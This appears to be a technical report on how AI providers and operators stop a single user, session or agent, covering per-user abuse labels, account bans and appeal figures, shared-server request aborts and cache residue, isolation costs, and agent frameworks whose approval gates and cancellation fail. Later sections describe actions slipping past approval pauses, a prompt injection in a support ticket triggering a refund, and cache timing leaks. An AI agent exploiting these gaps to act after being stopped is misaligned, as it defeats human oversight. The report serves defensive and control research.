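Hashing an email address doesn't fully hide it, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match. The operator can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the hash, but it must then keep using the same key. Changing the key would give every user a new identifier and lift every existing block.

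The label also has to come from the operator's server, because a user can alter anything an app on their own phone fills in. This matters for live voice, where a phone may connect directly to the model. OpenAI has the operator's server include the label when it requests the phone's temporary credential, which ties the label to that session.

Labels that identify individual users can also get lost at resellers. OpenRouter sells access to many providers' models through one API. According to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*, requests without a label share a single identity when they reach the provider, so a block that one user triggers can affect the operator's whole account. Operators can also register their end users with OpenRouter and later deactivate them, but this changes only the user's administrative status. OpenRouter continues to pass on that user's requests, so an operator could wrongly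 think it had cut the user off. In one of its request formats, Vercel cuts identifiers off after 64 characters, so users whose labels differ only after that point would be treated as one.

Labels don't help against a stolen key, because a thief can send any label or none. In *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a representative of the affected company wrote that OpenAI had closed its account, which was used only for three small website demos. The representative strongly suspected a leaked key. Nobody has confirmed this, but a whole organisation could plausibly lose access because of what a stranger did with its key.

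These weaknesses help explain why OpenAI keeps the power to suspend a whole organisation even when the operator labels its users. The API key is the only thing OpenAI can verify itself, so a dishonest operator could give a banned customer a new label every hour. Only a limit on the organisation would stop this.

### What Anthropic and Google offer

Anthropic's API has a similar field, called `user_id`. Anthropic asks for an opaque identifier without a name, email address or phone number, and says that it "may use" this to help detect abuse. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* adds that sending IDs is optional and allows Anthropic to pinpoint violations more precisely. Anthropic does not commit in either document to blocking only the user concerned. It advises operators to warn, throttle or suspend repeat offenders themselves, and reminds them that they may lose their own access if they break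 its terms.

Vercel forwards the same identifier to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, using each provider's own field, and tells its customers that action against a flagged user targets the identifier instead of the whole team's traffic. Anthropic's own documentation does not promise this much, so an operator that needs the guarantee should get it from Anthropic.

Google acts mainly on projects and customers. For the Gemini API, Google's *Additional usage policies* lists an email to discuss the problem, temporary usage limits, temporary suspension and, as a last resort, permanent closure, which can include other Google services. On its cloud platform, Google may ask a customer to explain flagged prompts. If the customer fails to deal with the behaviour, or the abuse is severe or keeps recurring, Google may suspend access to its AI platform or to Google Cloud services. A company that keeps its website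 and databases on Google Cloud could therefore lose access to them because of one user's prompts.

*Feature request*, a post on Google's forum, complains that Google can isolate abuse only by project, so one bad user puts the whole API key at risk. The developer who posted it has an app that lets people talk to Gemini by voice from their phones. The post asks for a per-user identifier that an app's user can't forge. This is one customer's view, but it is consistent with Google's published steps, and Vercel does not include Google's own models among those that receive its safety identifiers.

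Google can still block an account from just one product. In February 2026 it blocked some accounts from Antigravity, its AI coding tool, because their owners had routed outside applications through it and used too much computing power. Techzine's *Google intervenes in heavy use of Antigravity and Gemini* reports that those accounts could still use other Google services. Developers complained that the terms of use hadn't clearly forbidden this.

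### Two companies cut off in April 2026

On Friday, April 17, Anthropic cut off more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, a financial technology firm based in Argentina. Pato Molina, a Belo executive, made the case public. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* calls him the chief technology officer, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) calls him the chief executive. Anthropic told Belo by email that it had breached the usage policy, but did not say which rule it had broken, and offered a Google form as the only way to appeal. Employees lost their conversation histories and the integrations they relied on for daily work. Belo regained access after about 15 hours and said the suspension was a false positive.

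The cause is still unclear. Tom's Hardware thought an automated system was probably responsible, and could not tell whether Anthropic would have restored access without the bad publicity. The OECD incident database entry *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* attributes the suspension to automated safeguards with more confidence, but the entry is an AI-written summary of news coverage and contains no new evidence.

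The evidence for a whole organisation being cut off is a forum post from April 21, *Anthropic bans orgs without warning* (alpinisme, 2026). It describes an unnamed agricultural technology company where everyone woke up on Monday to an email suspending their Claude account. alpinisme first put the number of users at about 70, then corrected it to 110. Each email read like a ban on one person, so alpinisme realised the whole company was affected only after talking to colleagues. Anthropic had not warned the administrators, and a day and a half later it had not replied to the appeal.

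alpinisme objected to banning a company for one individual's behaviour, but did not know whether that was what had happened. Conversations about fertiliser or GPS satellites seemed possible triggers. Anthropic may have had a good reason that the employees knew nothing about.

If the post is accurate, the suspension was both too broad and too narrow. It blocked the chat accounts of 110 people, but the company's API account, which it paid for separately, kept working, and the company even received a renewal bill for it. The administrators could no longer see that account's usage because Anthropic had banned their email addresses. If someone at the company really was misusing Claude, that person could have continued through the API while the people responsible for supervising its use were locked out.

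Missing labels can't explain either suspension, because the employees had their own accounts and Anthropic could already tell them apart. Anthropic may have concluded that the organisation was at fault, an automated rule may have acted on something the accounts shared, such as an email domain or payment method, or someone may have made a mistake. The public evidence doesn't show which of these is most likely.

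Whatever happened here, banning a whole company for one person's conduct lets that person sabotage the company. As alpinisme pointed out, a disgruntled employee could deliberately get everybody cut off. A competitor could do the same to an operator by signing up for its product and sending forbidden requests.

### What the ban figures can tell us

Neither case shows how often bans are mistaken, since people rarely publicise the ones they deserved. Anthropic's half-yearly totals cover far more accounts. From January to June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, so about 11% of appeals succeeded (Anthropic, 2026). That was up from 4.2% in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 2.9% in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 3.3% in the second half of 2025.

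| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturned per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

Most people who ask about Anthropic's false-positive rate probably want to know what share of its bans were mistakes. The 11% doesn't measure that, because there were only 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. It isn't the false-positive rate in the strict sense either. That rate is the share of innocent users whom Anthropic bans, and nobody can calculate it without knowing how many innocent users there are.

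Mistakes are probably more common among the bans that people appeal than among bans overall. Someone who runs thousands of fake accounts may find it easier to create more than to appeal, while a paying customer who did nothing wrong has every reason to complain. But some innocent users won't appeal, because they miss the email or decide that the account isn't worth the trouble.

The share of bans that were mistakes could fall anywhere in a wide range. If the 42,000 overturned bans were the only mistakes, the share would be 0.37%. If mistakes were as common among unappealed bans as among appealed ones, it would be 11%, or about 1.2 million accounts. If, for illustration, 1% of unappealed bans were mistakes, that would add about 110,000 to the 42,000 and bring the share to 1.3%. The true share could also fall outside this range, because reviewers can reject a good appeal or forgive a real violation,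 and some of the appeals may concern bans from an earlier period.

Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold and appeals rose at about the same rate, but successful appeals rose 25-fold. Anthropic may have banned people more carelessly as it banned more of them. It may also have started to review appeals more thoroughly, or more generously. A longer list of offences probably doesn't explain the jump, because Anthropic had already added breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported countries to its stated grounds for a ban in the report for the second half of 2025.

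The totals combine every kind of account and don't show how many people Anthropic banned because of something a colleague did, so outsiders can't use them to tell how common cases like Belo's are.

### Ending one conversation

Ending one conversation is the narrowest stop that lasts beyond a single request. In August 2025, Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 do this themselves in its chat app. Anthropic intended it as a last resort, mostly for when a user persisted with abuse or harmful requests after the model had tried several times to redirect the conversation. The user can't send more messages in that chat but can start a new one immediately, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Other chats on the account are unaffected.

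A model's ability to end a conversation is not strictly a kill switch, because it depends on the model's cooperation. It also does little to restrain a determined user. Anthropic introduced it mainly as a precaution in case its models have welfare that matters, and letting a model leave one unpleasant exchange may be enough for that purpose.

OpenAI uses a system outside the model to stop conversations. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that the company monitors its Astra models for signs that an agent has misunderstood its instructions, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. Because this monitoring looks for mistakes by the agent, the user whose conversation is stopped may have done nothing wrong.

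If OpenAI pauses the conversation, the user can read what the monitor found, compare it with what they wanted and, where the option is available, let the agent continue. The monitor remains active and can pause the conversation again. The conversation can also end permanently on a phone, or when the customer has arranged for OpenAI not to retain its data, and then OpenAI can't give a detailed explanation either. Conversations that the system stops in the API can never resume. OpenAI advises users to review the work the agent has done, and it mentions no bar on starting a new conversation.

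OpenAI applies the monitor to Astra requests in its newer Responses API only when they use certain features, such as reasoning that persists between requests. It doesn't apply the monitor to the older Chat Completions API, so an operator that chooses that API leaves its agents without this protection.

The monitor also runs alongside the model and does not approve each action in advance, so an agent may have done some damage before the alert arrives. OpenAI's alert to the operator includes a field called `request_paused`, but OpenAI cautions that a value of "true" means only that it has registered the block, not that the response has stopped running.

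## What happens on shared servers when one session is stopped?

To stop a reply that is already running, a server has to drop one request from the batch and carry on with the rest.

The public documentation for vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, describes how a shared server stops one session. Large providers may run different software, but most serving programs use the same basic method.

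### One step at a time

A language model writes a reply one token at a time. (A token here is a word or part of a word, not the credential an agent shows to other systems.) Each token requires a pass through the whole model, but one pass can produce the next token for many replies at once, which is much more efficient than running a separate pass for every user.

Before every pass, vLLM's scheduler compiles a list of requests and the number of tokens to process for each. A request in the middle of its reply usually gets one token, while a new request may get its entire prompt. The chips run the pass, the server sends out the results, and the scheduler compiles a new list. The list can be long; the serving program described in AMD's *ATOM scheduling & KV cache guide* puts up to 512 sequences in one batch by default.

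vLLM stores the results of earlier computation in a KV cache, which it divides into blocks of a fixed number of tokens (vLLM, *Automatic Prefix Caching*). Requests that begin with the same text can share the blocks for that text, and vLLM counts how many requests are using each block.

An abort takes effect between passes, when the scheduler leaves the request out of the next batch and frees the request's memory blocks. The scheduler can't remove one user's request from a pass that is already running, because the pass is a single computation for the whole batch.

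Suppose four people are in a batch. Ana, Ben and Chloe use the same travel assistant, whose standing instructions are eight tokens long, and Dev uses another company's product. Each block holds four tokens. (These sizes are invented and much smaller than real ones.) Someone orders a stop on Ben's request during pass 100. When that pass ends, the cache looks like this:

| User | Tokens in the cache | Blocks for the shared instructions | Own blocks | Tokens to process in pass 101 |
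|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 14 | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 1 |
| Ben | 17 | 0, 1 | 4, 5, 6 | 0 |
| Chloe | 11 | 0, 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Dev | 7 | none | 8, 9 | 1 |

Pass 101 continues the other three replies normally. Blocks 0 and 1 now serve two requests instead of three, so vLLM keeps them. No other request is using blocks 4, 5 and 6, so vLLM adds them to a queue of free blocks that later requests can use.

Free blocks can still hold data. vLLM indexes every full block by its text and the text before it. Blocks 4 and 5 are full, so they stay in the index after the abort, and a later request that begins with exactly the same text as Ben's can reuse them. vLLM removes them from the index only when it needs their space. It removes the end of a conversation first, so the beginning of Ben's would last longest. Block 6 was never full, so it never entered the index, but the documentation doesn't mention a step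 that wipes it.

Ana, Chloe and Dev would probably not notice any of this. *Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) describes a similar test on the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In each trial, Sun and Xiao sent one request with either a very long prompt or a 64-token one, then tried to tell which it was from the response times of their other requests. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is certainty, the results for requests sent just afterwards were between −0.010 and −0.004, no better than chance. The test covered only the companies' smaller models, and it added work instead of removing it. But if adding a very long request doesn't visibly slow other requests, removing one is unlikely to affect them. A small private server may be different, since researchers have detected such effects in laboratory setups.

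### From a session to a list of requests

vLLM's scheduler can end one request, a list of requests or all of them. It has no command for ending a session or a user's requests, so the provider's own software has to record which requests belong to whom.

A mistake in that software could stop many more sessions than intended. The scheduler ends every request if the caller passes "None" instead of a list of IDs. If a lookup failed and returned "None" rather than an empty list, an attempt to stop one session would end everyone's requests on that copy of the program. This bug is hypothetical but fairly ordinary, and a provider could test for it.

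The provider should first refuse new requests from the session and then abort those already running. Otherwise, an agent may send a new request just after the provider has looked up the session's request IDs, and the abort would miss it. Aborting an ID that isn't in the scheduler's queue has no effect. vLLM's pause settings can't block a single session because they apply to all users. One holds back new requests while the running ones continue, and another holds back everything.

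An operator running its own vLLM server may have no direct way to abort a request by its ID. An answer in the forum thread *How is vLLM handling internal queue requests?*, apparently from the forum's automated assistant, says that vLLM has no official endpoint for this but cancels a request when the client disconnects. The operator would have to cut the connection, and any gateway between the client and vLLM would have to pass the disconnection on.

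vLLM's bug fix *Eagerly abort cancelled final-step requests* explains that cancelling a request during its last pass used to have no effect, because the server treated the request as complete. This was usually harmless, as the reply was about to end anyway. But some services use one group of machines to read prompts and another to write replies, and there the first group kept the cancelled request's cache blocks reserved for a handover that never came. Other users had less cache space until a timeout released the blocks.

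### What the stop leaves behind

Aborting a request ends the computation, but the session's data remains in several places. Credentials and jobs on other companies' systems may also remain, and these need separate measures. Before deleting any of the session's data, the operator should ask whether doing so would disrupt other users and whether investigators will need it.

| What remains | Does deleting it affect other users? | Does keeping it preserve evidence? |
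|---|---|---|
| Prefix cache | Yes, if the software can only clear the whole cache | Very little, and not for long |
| Saved conversation | No, unless several people share it | Yes; usually the best record |
| Long-term memory | Yes, if several users or agents share it | Yes; it shows what later sessions could have picked up |
| Files | Yes, if they are in a shared folder | Yes, including any programs the agent installed |

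It is difficult to delete one user's part of a prefix cache. In the forum thread *Prefix Cache control*, an operator asked how to delete the cached text of a single chat after its user had disconnected. The reply was that this is unnecessary because vLLM removes old blocks automatically. The scheduler has a reset command, but it clears the whole cache. If other requests are using the cache, the operator can either wait until they finish or have the reset push them all back into the waiting queue, which delays them but keeps their place in the conversation. A reset would be disproportionate if the only concern were a couple of blocks left by one user, since they will soon be removed anyway.

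An operator can instead make those blocks unreachable. vLLM lets a request carry a "salt", a string that becomes part of the label of the request's first block, so that only requests with the same salt can reuse that block and the ones after it. If each session has its own secret salt, the operator can retire the salt when it stops the session. No later request will then match that session's blocks, which vLLM overwrites in time. NVIDIA's *KV Cache System* describes the same feature in the company's serving software, which lets all requests share blocks by default.

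Long-term memory causes more trouble because agents copy it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep data between sessions. It finds more research on storing and retrieving this data than on controlling or undoing it, and calls rollback "the rarest capability".

Suppose a hijacked session writes a note saying that a supplier has changed its bank account, and that night the agent merges the note into a summary of all suppliers. Deleting the note leaves the false account number in the summary, where another session may find it weeks later. Restoring yesterday's version of the memory would remove the number, but a team sharing that memory would lose a day of legitimate updates. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, likewise conclude that rollback becomes much harder once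 several agents share memory. If every record, including each summary, listed the sessions it came from, the operator could hide only the affected records and keep a copy for investigators.

Files can also change how later sessions behave. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four open-source agents in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. Agents of this type, which people run in their own environments, can install new skills from a marketplace or modify their own code, so a stopped session may leave behind a changed agent as well as documents. All four agents also mixed trusted and untrusted text in one context, so an instruction hidden in an old file could plausibly influence a new session. If only the stopped session used the workspace, the operator can copy it for investigators and then delete it without affecting anyone else. In a shared folder, colleagues may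 already depend on files that the agent changed.

Saved conversations are simpler because each is normally a separate record, so deleting one doesn't affect other users. Keeping it gives investigators the prompts, replies and tool calls in order. The operator mainly has to make sure nobody can resume the conversation, which requires the server to check who is asking for it.

### A server that did not check

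Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama found a server that left out this check (*The Illusion of Local Privacy*, September 2026). They tested three programs that people use to run language models on their own computers: the server that comes with llama.cpp, a popular open-source program, and the desktop applications LM Studio and Ollama. They used four open models with 4 billion to 14 billion parameters.

In the main experiment, two clients with different valid keys shared one llama.cpp server. The first client saved a conversation containing a random secret. The second client then asked the server to restore that conversation. The server did so in all 200 trials, 50 with each of four models. It checked that the second client had a valid key, but not that the saved conversation belonged to that client.

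The second client then asked the model to continue the conversation, and the reply included the secret in 126 of the 200 trials. The result depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Conversation restored | Secret reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Nemotron | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Phi-4 | 50 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

The wrong client had already obtained the conversation every time before Phi-4 continued the text. Phi-4 tended not to repeat the secret, but this does not make it a safe choice.

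A flaw like this could undo a stop on one user. If the operator blocked the first client's key but left the saved conversation in place, someone with another key, possibly the same person using a second account, could restore the conversation and continue it. The operator therefore needs to block the saved conversation as well as the user.

Ibrahim and colleagues also showed that a client could tell from response times whether the server had recently processed a prompt with a particular beginning. Replies started sooner when that beginning was in the shared prefix cache. With Gemma, the average delay before the first token was about 0.3 seconds for cached text and 3 seconds for new text. Across 50 cached and 50 new requests per model, the two sets of times never overlapped, even over a real internet connection. An aborted request could still be detected this way, because its full blocks can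 stay in the cache.

The study also found text in the server's ordinary memory. After 12 clients had used one server process in turn, the memory still contained prompts from 11 of them. A patch that wiped some of the places where prompts collect reduced the amount of recoverable text by 69%, but some text from 11 of the 12 clients remained. Wiping the KV cache changed the average response time by less than 0.6%, but it is difficult to find all the copies that the software makes while it handles a prompt.

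Ending the process worked better. In a separate test, Ibrahim and colleagues found none of the prompts in the memory they examined after the server had shut down, although this doesn't prove that the computer had physically erased them. But ending the process on a shared server stops everyone's sessions, so an operator that wants to clear one user's data from memory may have to interrupt all the others or wait until the next planned restart.

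Logs can outlast a restart. By default, LM Studio wrote prompts to a plain-text log, where the researchers could still read them days later. Turning off one setting prevented this, and the researchers found no such copies from Ollama. Such a log would help an investigator, but users who believed their prompts had disappeared might object.

These results don't show that ChatGPT, Claude or any other commercial service has the same flaws. Ibrahim and colleagues ran every attack on their own machines, with llama.cpp's option for saving conversations turned on. They also found 1,221 llama.cpp servers reachable from the public internet, but for ethical reasons they didn't test whether any were vulnerable.

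The timing leak is also likely to be weaker on a busy service. Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found in *CacheSolidarity* that the timing gap between cached and new text shrinks as more requests arrive, because queueing time hides the time that the cache saves. At high request rates, they could hardly tell the two apart. This gives large providers some protection, although their servers won't be busy at every hour.

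### What isolation costs

Sharing servers lowers cost and delay, but isolating users from each other lets the operator stop one user's session and remove everything that belongs to that user without affecting anyone else's work. The operator can choose separately how far to isolate caches, processes, chips and the agent's working environment, and some of these cost much more to isolate than others.

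Giving each customer account its own cache reduces throughput fairly little. On a test cluster of eight model servers, Sun and Xiao found that separating caches by account kept 94.5% of the throughput of a cache shared by everyone. Many providers seem to have accepted this kind of loss already. An earlier audit found users sharing caches on 7 of 17 commercial APIs, and providers then restricted sharing to a single account.

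But one account can belong to an operator with thousands of end users, who still share a cache with each other. If each user is isolated, the server has to process the operator's standing instructions again for every user. In an illustrative case with 2,000-token instructions and 1,000 users, the server might process 2,000 tokens with a shared cache and 2 million with separate caches. Pennas and colleagues built a system that stops sharing a piece of text only when it detects a suspicious-looking pattern of reuse. Compared with isolating every user, it reused up to 70% more cached data and reduced latency by up to 30%. Those are best cases, but they cast doubt on vLLM's claim that salts protect users "without compromising performance". Adding a salt may not slow the server by itself, but it prevents sharing that would have reduced the server's work.

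Other researchers keep one shared cache and hide the difference in timing. Sun and Xiao's system delays a reply until about when it would have been ready without the other user's cached text. It kept up to 98.4% of the throughput of full sharing and added at most a quarter of a second to the 90th-percentile wait for the first token. *Mirage* (2026) disguises the timing only when requests show a pattern typical of someone probing the cache. Both protect privacy while keeping most of the benefits of sharing, but neither makes a stop cleaner, because the stopped session's blocks remain in the shared cache.

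**Separate processes** would let an operator clear one user's memory by ending that user's process, but each process normally needs its own copy of the model. The largest model that Ibrahim and colleagues tested takes up 9 GB even when compressed, so 100 users would need 900 GB for the model copies alone. This approach makes sense only for small models or few customers.

Separate processes can also interfere with each other if they share a chip. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, or MPS, lets several programs run on one chip at the same time. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* explains that if one program causes a fatal fault, MPS reports the fault to every program on the affected chips without identifying which one caused it. All of them must exit before MPS accepts new work there. The fault can also affect a program on a different chip. In NVIDIA's example, program A uses chip 0, program B uses chips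 0 and 1, program C uses chip 1, and program D uses chip 2. A fault in A forces B and C to exit as well, because B uses both chips, while D keeps running.

A deliberate stop can have a similar effect. If an operator ends a program with Ctrl-C or an ordinary kill signal while the chip is still working for it, the other programs may hang, fail or produce corrupted results, and the operator must then restart them all. The safe method is to tell MPS to terminate the program's work on the chip, and to kill the program only after MPS confirms this. New programs can't connect during the clean-up, but those already connected are unaffected, according to NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting Guide*.

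Better software could reduce this risk. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS*, modified part of NVIDIA's driver so that memory-access faults end only the program that caused them. An earlier study covering 2.1 million hours of chip use found that 94% of faults were of this type. The modification can't contain faults that NVIDIA's closed software handles, so the researchers kept a standby process ready for those. In their case study, it restored full speed in 355 milliseconds. NVIDIA has since added its own fault isolation to MPS, but only between fixed partitions of the chip, which gives up some of the flexibility that makes MPS attractive.

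**Partitioned chips** provide a firmer boundary. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides one chip into as many as seven parts. NVIDIA's *MIG User Guide* says that each part has its own route through the memory system, and NVIDIA states that a failure in one part doesn't affect programs in the others. An operator could therefore stop everything in one part and leave the others running. Time-slicing, by contrast, has programs take turns on the whole chip and provides no isolation, according to AWS's *Use multi-instance GPUs (MIG) with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS*.

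MIG wastes capacity. It offers only a few fixed sizes, as Liu and colleagues point out, and an operator can't change them until the running work finishes. Seven parts is also far fewer than the hundreds of sequences one batch can hold. Dividing an 80 GB chip seven ways gives each part at most about 11 GB. A 9 GB model would fit but leave only about 2 GB for the KV cache and everything else. Large models wouldn't fit. MIG is therefore a reasonable way to separate a handful of tenants that use small models, but not individual users of a service like ChatGPT.

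**Dedicated chips** suit large tenants, but the tenants pay for them even when they are idle. The operator should still check how the chips are connected. AMD's *GPU reset behavior on XGMI systems* cautions that when fast links join several AMD chips, resetting one can affect the others. If two tenants had chips in the same linked group, resetting one tenant's chip could interrupt the other tenant.

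**A virtual machine per session** gives each agent a separate simulated computer, with its own operating system, where it can run its tools and keep its files while the model stays on the shared servers. Pirch and colleagues describe lighter versions, called wrappers, which run an existing agent inside a sandbox or container. Containers use fewer resources than virtual machines because they share the host computer's operating system, but this sharing also weakens the boundary.

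The cost of giving each session its own virtual machine depends mostly on how much memory each session reserves. If each machine took 2 GB, for example, 10,000 simultaneous sessions would need 20 TB, and users would also wait for their machines to start. That is expensive for a chat app whose users only exchange text. It is easier to justify for an agent that runs code for an hour, especially since much of the damage could occur in the agent's program and files.

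For most agents, this looks like a better compromise than giving each user a private copy of the model. The model's weights normally don't change while it answers requests, so sharing them doesn't carry anything from one session into the next. The conversation, tools and files do change, and an operator needs to be able to remove them. The virtual machine has to contain them all, because destroying it won't undo changes the agent made to a shared folder or a team's long-term memory.

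Deleting the machine also destroys the evidence inside it. An operator that may need to investigate should disconnect the machine from the network, pause it, and copy its disk and memory before deleting it. The copy contains the user's private data and perhaps working passwords, so the operator has to restrict access to it and decide in advance when to delete it.

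## Why can an agent's work continue after its session is stopped?

Deleting a session's virtual machine ends the programs inside it, but by then the agent may have handed work to systems outside. Suppose a travel company's agent is arranging a conference trip for 40 people. By noon it has:

- started a **sub-agent**, a second agent that handles part of the task, to compare flights;
- put a **job in a queue** to confirm the hotel at 6 p.m.;
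- set a **timer** to check prices again overnight;
- given a car-hire company's booking agent a **delegated credential**, which lets it charge the travel company's account;
- sent the hotel a **request to hold 40 rooms**, which the hotel has accepted.

If the operator stops the session at 12:05, all of this can carry on. The sub-agent may run on another company's machines, and it keeps working unless someone stops it too. The queue stores the hotel job until a worker (a program that carries out queued jobs) picks it up, and neither needs the original agent. The timer may start a new session with a new ID, so a block on the old session's ID wouldn't apply to it. The car-hire credential works until it expires or someone revokes it, and the hotel is holding the rooms in its own system. Aborting the agent's current request on the model server affects none of these.

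Sending each system a cancellation message may not stop an agent's work. According to Zhu and Wang (2026) in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, two common protocols, MCP (which connects agents to tools) and A2A (which connects agents to each other), treat cancellation as cooperative. The other system agrees to try to stop, but its acknowledgement doesn't prove that the work has ended.

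### Four promises a stop should keep

An operator might at least expect the agent's own program to obey. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested this on six open-source frameworks, the software that developers use to build and run agents. These frameworks offer up to three ways to stop a run: an approval gate, which pauses it until a person decides; cancellation; and a time limit. Khan wrote down four promises that these controls seem to make:

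1. While a run waits for approval, none of the actions it is supposed to hold back takes place.
2. An action that the person rejects never takes place.
3. When the run resumes, no action takes place twice.
4. Once the framework reports that it has cancelled the run or that time has run out, no further action takes place.

Khan acknowledges that no framework formally guarantees all this. But LangGraph's documentation, for example, describes its approval feature as a way to "pause graph execution", which most developers would probably take to mean that the whole run pauses.

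The main tests used no language model. Khan wrote very small workflows in which ordinary functions stood in for the agent's steps and each "action" was a log entry. Khan decided in advance what would count as a broken promise, then checked when each entry appeared and how many times. Without a model there is no randomness, so a failure must come from the framework. Such tests can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens.

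None of the six frameworks kept all the promises that applied to it.

| Framework | Action goes ahead during an approval pause | Action repeats on resuming | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, for some tools | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, for some tools | No |
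| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, for some tools | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, for some tools | No |
| CrewAI | Has no such gate | Not tested | Yes, for some tools | Yes, and the caller has to wait for it |

The comparison of time limits is a little uneven. LangGraph's Python version and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program.

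### The sibling leak

The failures during an approval pause all happen because the framework pauses only the branch of the run that is waiting for approval, while other branches continue. Suppose one branch asks a manager to approve the conference trip while another pays the hotel deposit. By the time the manager clicks "reject", the second branch has already paid. Khan calls this a sibling leak, because the two branches belong to the same step of the run. It appeared in all five frameworks that have an approval gate. CrewAI has no such gate, because it asks for a person's feedback only after a tool has run.

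The second branch finishes before the framework returns control to anyone who could answer, so the manager couldn't stop it by reacting faster. But a developer can avoid this by putting the approval check directly before the action that needs it. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, each with one approval gate. All 577 actions alongside the gate in the same step ran during the pause. The 363 actions behind the gate on its own branch all waited, as did the 331 actions on other branches that were due in a later step.

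Khan then had four real models plan the work, each in 300 runs on LangGraph. An action went ahead during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's chat model. This happened in every run where a model planned the consequential action alongside another one, and in no other runs.

That 18% is a poor estimate of everyday risk. Khan chose three tasks that tend to produce this kind of plan. The test program also attached the approval pause to one branch and ran the consequential action on another. In many of the models' plans, the other calls were harmless lookups, so if a developer had attached the approval to the consequential action, only the lookups would have run without approval. The models tested are also well behind today's best, which may plan differently.

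How often agents plan this way seems to depend mostly on the task. In customer-service tasks from τ-bench, an independent benchmark, Khan found 71 batches of tool calls that included a consequential action. None also included a harmless lookup, although 9 of GPT-4o's 52 batches contained two or more consequential actions. When Khan wrote tasks with two separate consequential steps, such as deploying software and notifying a team, GPT-4o started both at once in all 500 runs. An attacker can also encourage such plans. When Khan hid a refund instruction in a support ticket, the models planned the refund alongside other calls in 121 of 400 runs, and the refund went through during the pause in all 121.

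### Late effects after cancellation and timeout

A framework can report that it has cancelled a run, yet the agent's email still goes out a moment later. This usually happens when a tool runs on a worker thread, a separate line of execution that the framework can't interrupt. In Python, the same tool may stop cleanly if it was written in the asynchronous style, which lets the framework interrupt it while it waits. In LangGraph.js, even asynchronous tools kept running, because JavaScript can't interrupt them. An operator would have to know how each tool was written to predict whether cancellation will work.

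Time limits have the same weakness, but the frameworks handle it differently. OpenAI's framework doesn't allow a time limit on a tool that it can't interrupt, so the developer learns of the problem before the agent runs. CrewAI keeps the caller waiting past the deadline until the action finishes, and only then reports a timeout. OpenAI's approach is better, and it shows that the problem is avoidable.

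When someone pauses a session to investigate it and then resumes it, the agent can repeat actions it has already taken. LangGraph restarts the interrupted step from the beginning, so the agent repeats any payment it already made in that step. Systems that record each completed action avoid this. Khan tested one, Temporal, and found no repeats, but the other failures remained: an action alongside the approval pause still went ahead, and some actions took effect after cancellation or the time limit.

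Khan also found 13 public bug reports of some of these failures, including one about a LlamaIndex workflow that ran to completion after its user had cancelled it. The reports support the findings on repeats and late effects fairly well. None describes a sibling's action taking place while someone was deciding, so the evidence for that failure comes only from Khan's tests.

### A gate outside the framework

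Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that every tool must ask before it acts. The tool sends the ID of its run and a name for the action, such as "refund for order 812". SoundGate then goes through a short list of checks:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If SoundGate has already allowed this action once in this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse.
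4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, allow it.

The first check, a fence, blocks actions from stopped work at the point where they would take effect. A leftover thread may keep computing after the operator cancels its run, but if it tries to send an email, SoundGate blocks it. Each cancellation applies to one named run, so other users' actions still go through. An operator can add a customer's ID to the run's name to keep tenants separate.

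With SoundGate in place, no action went ahead during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs. SoundGate added a median of 1.1 milliseconds, and at most 3.3, to each action that changes something, in tasks that took 30 to 40 seconds. Khan measured this delay on only 20 such actions, all of them legitimate, and SoundGate allowed them all. If SoundGate saves each decision to disk before replying, so that its record of cancelled runs survives a crash, a typical check takes 7 to 11 milliseconds, which is still very little for a payment or an email.

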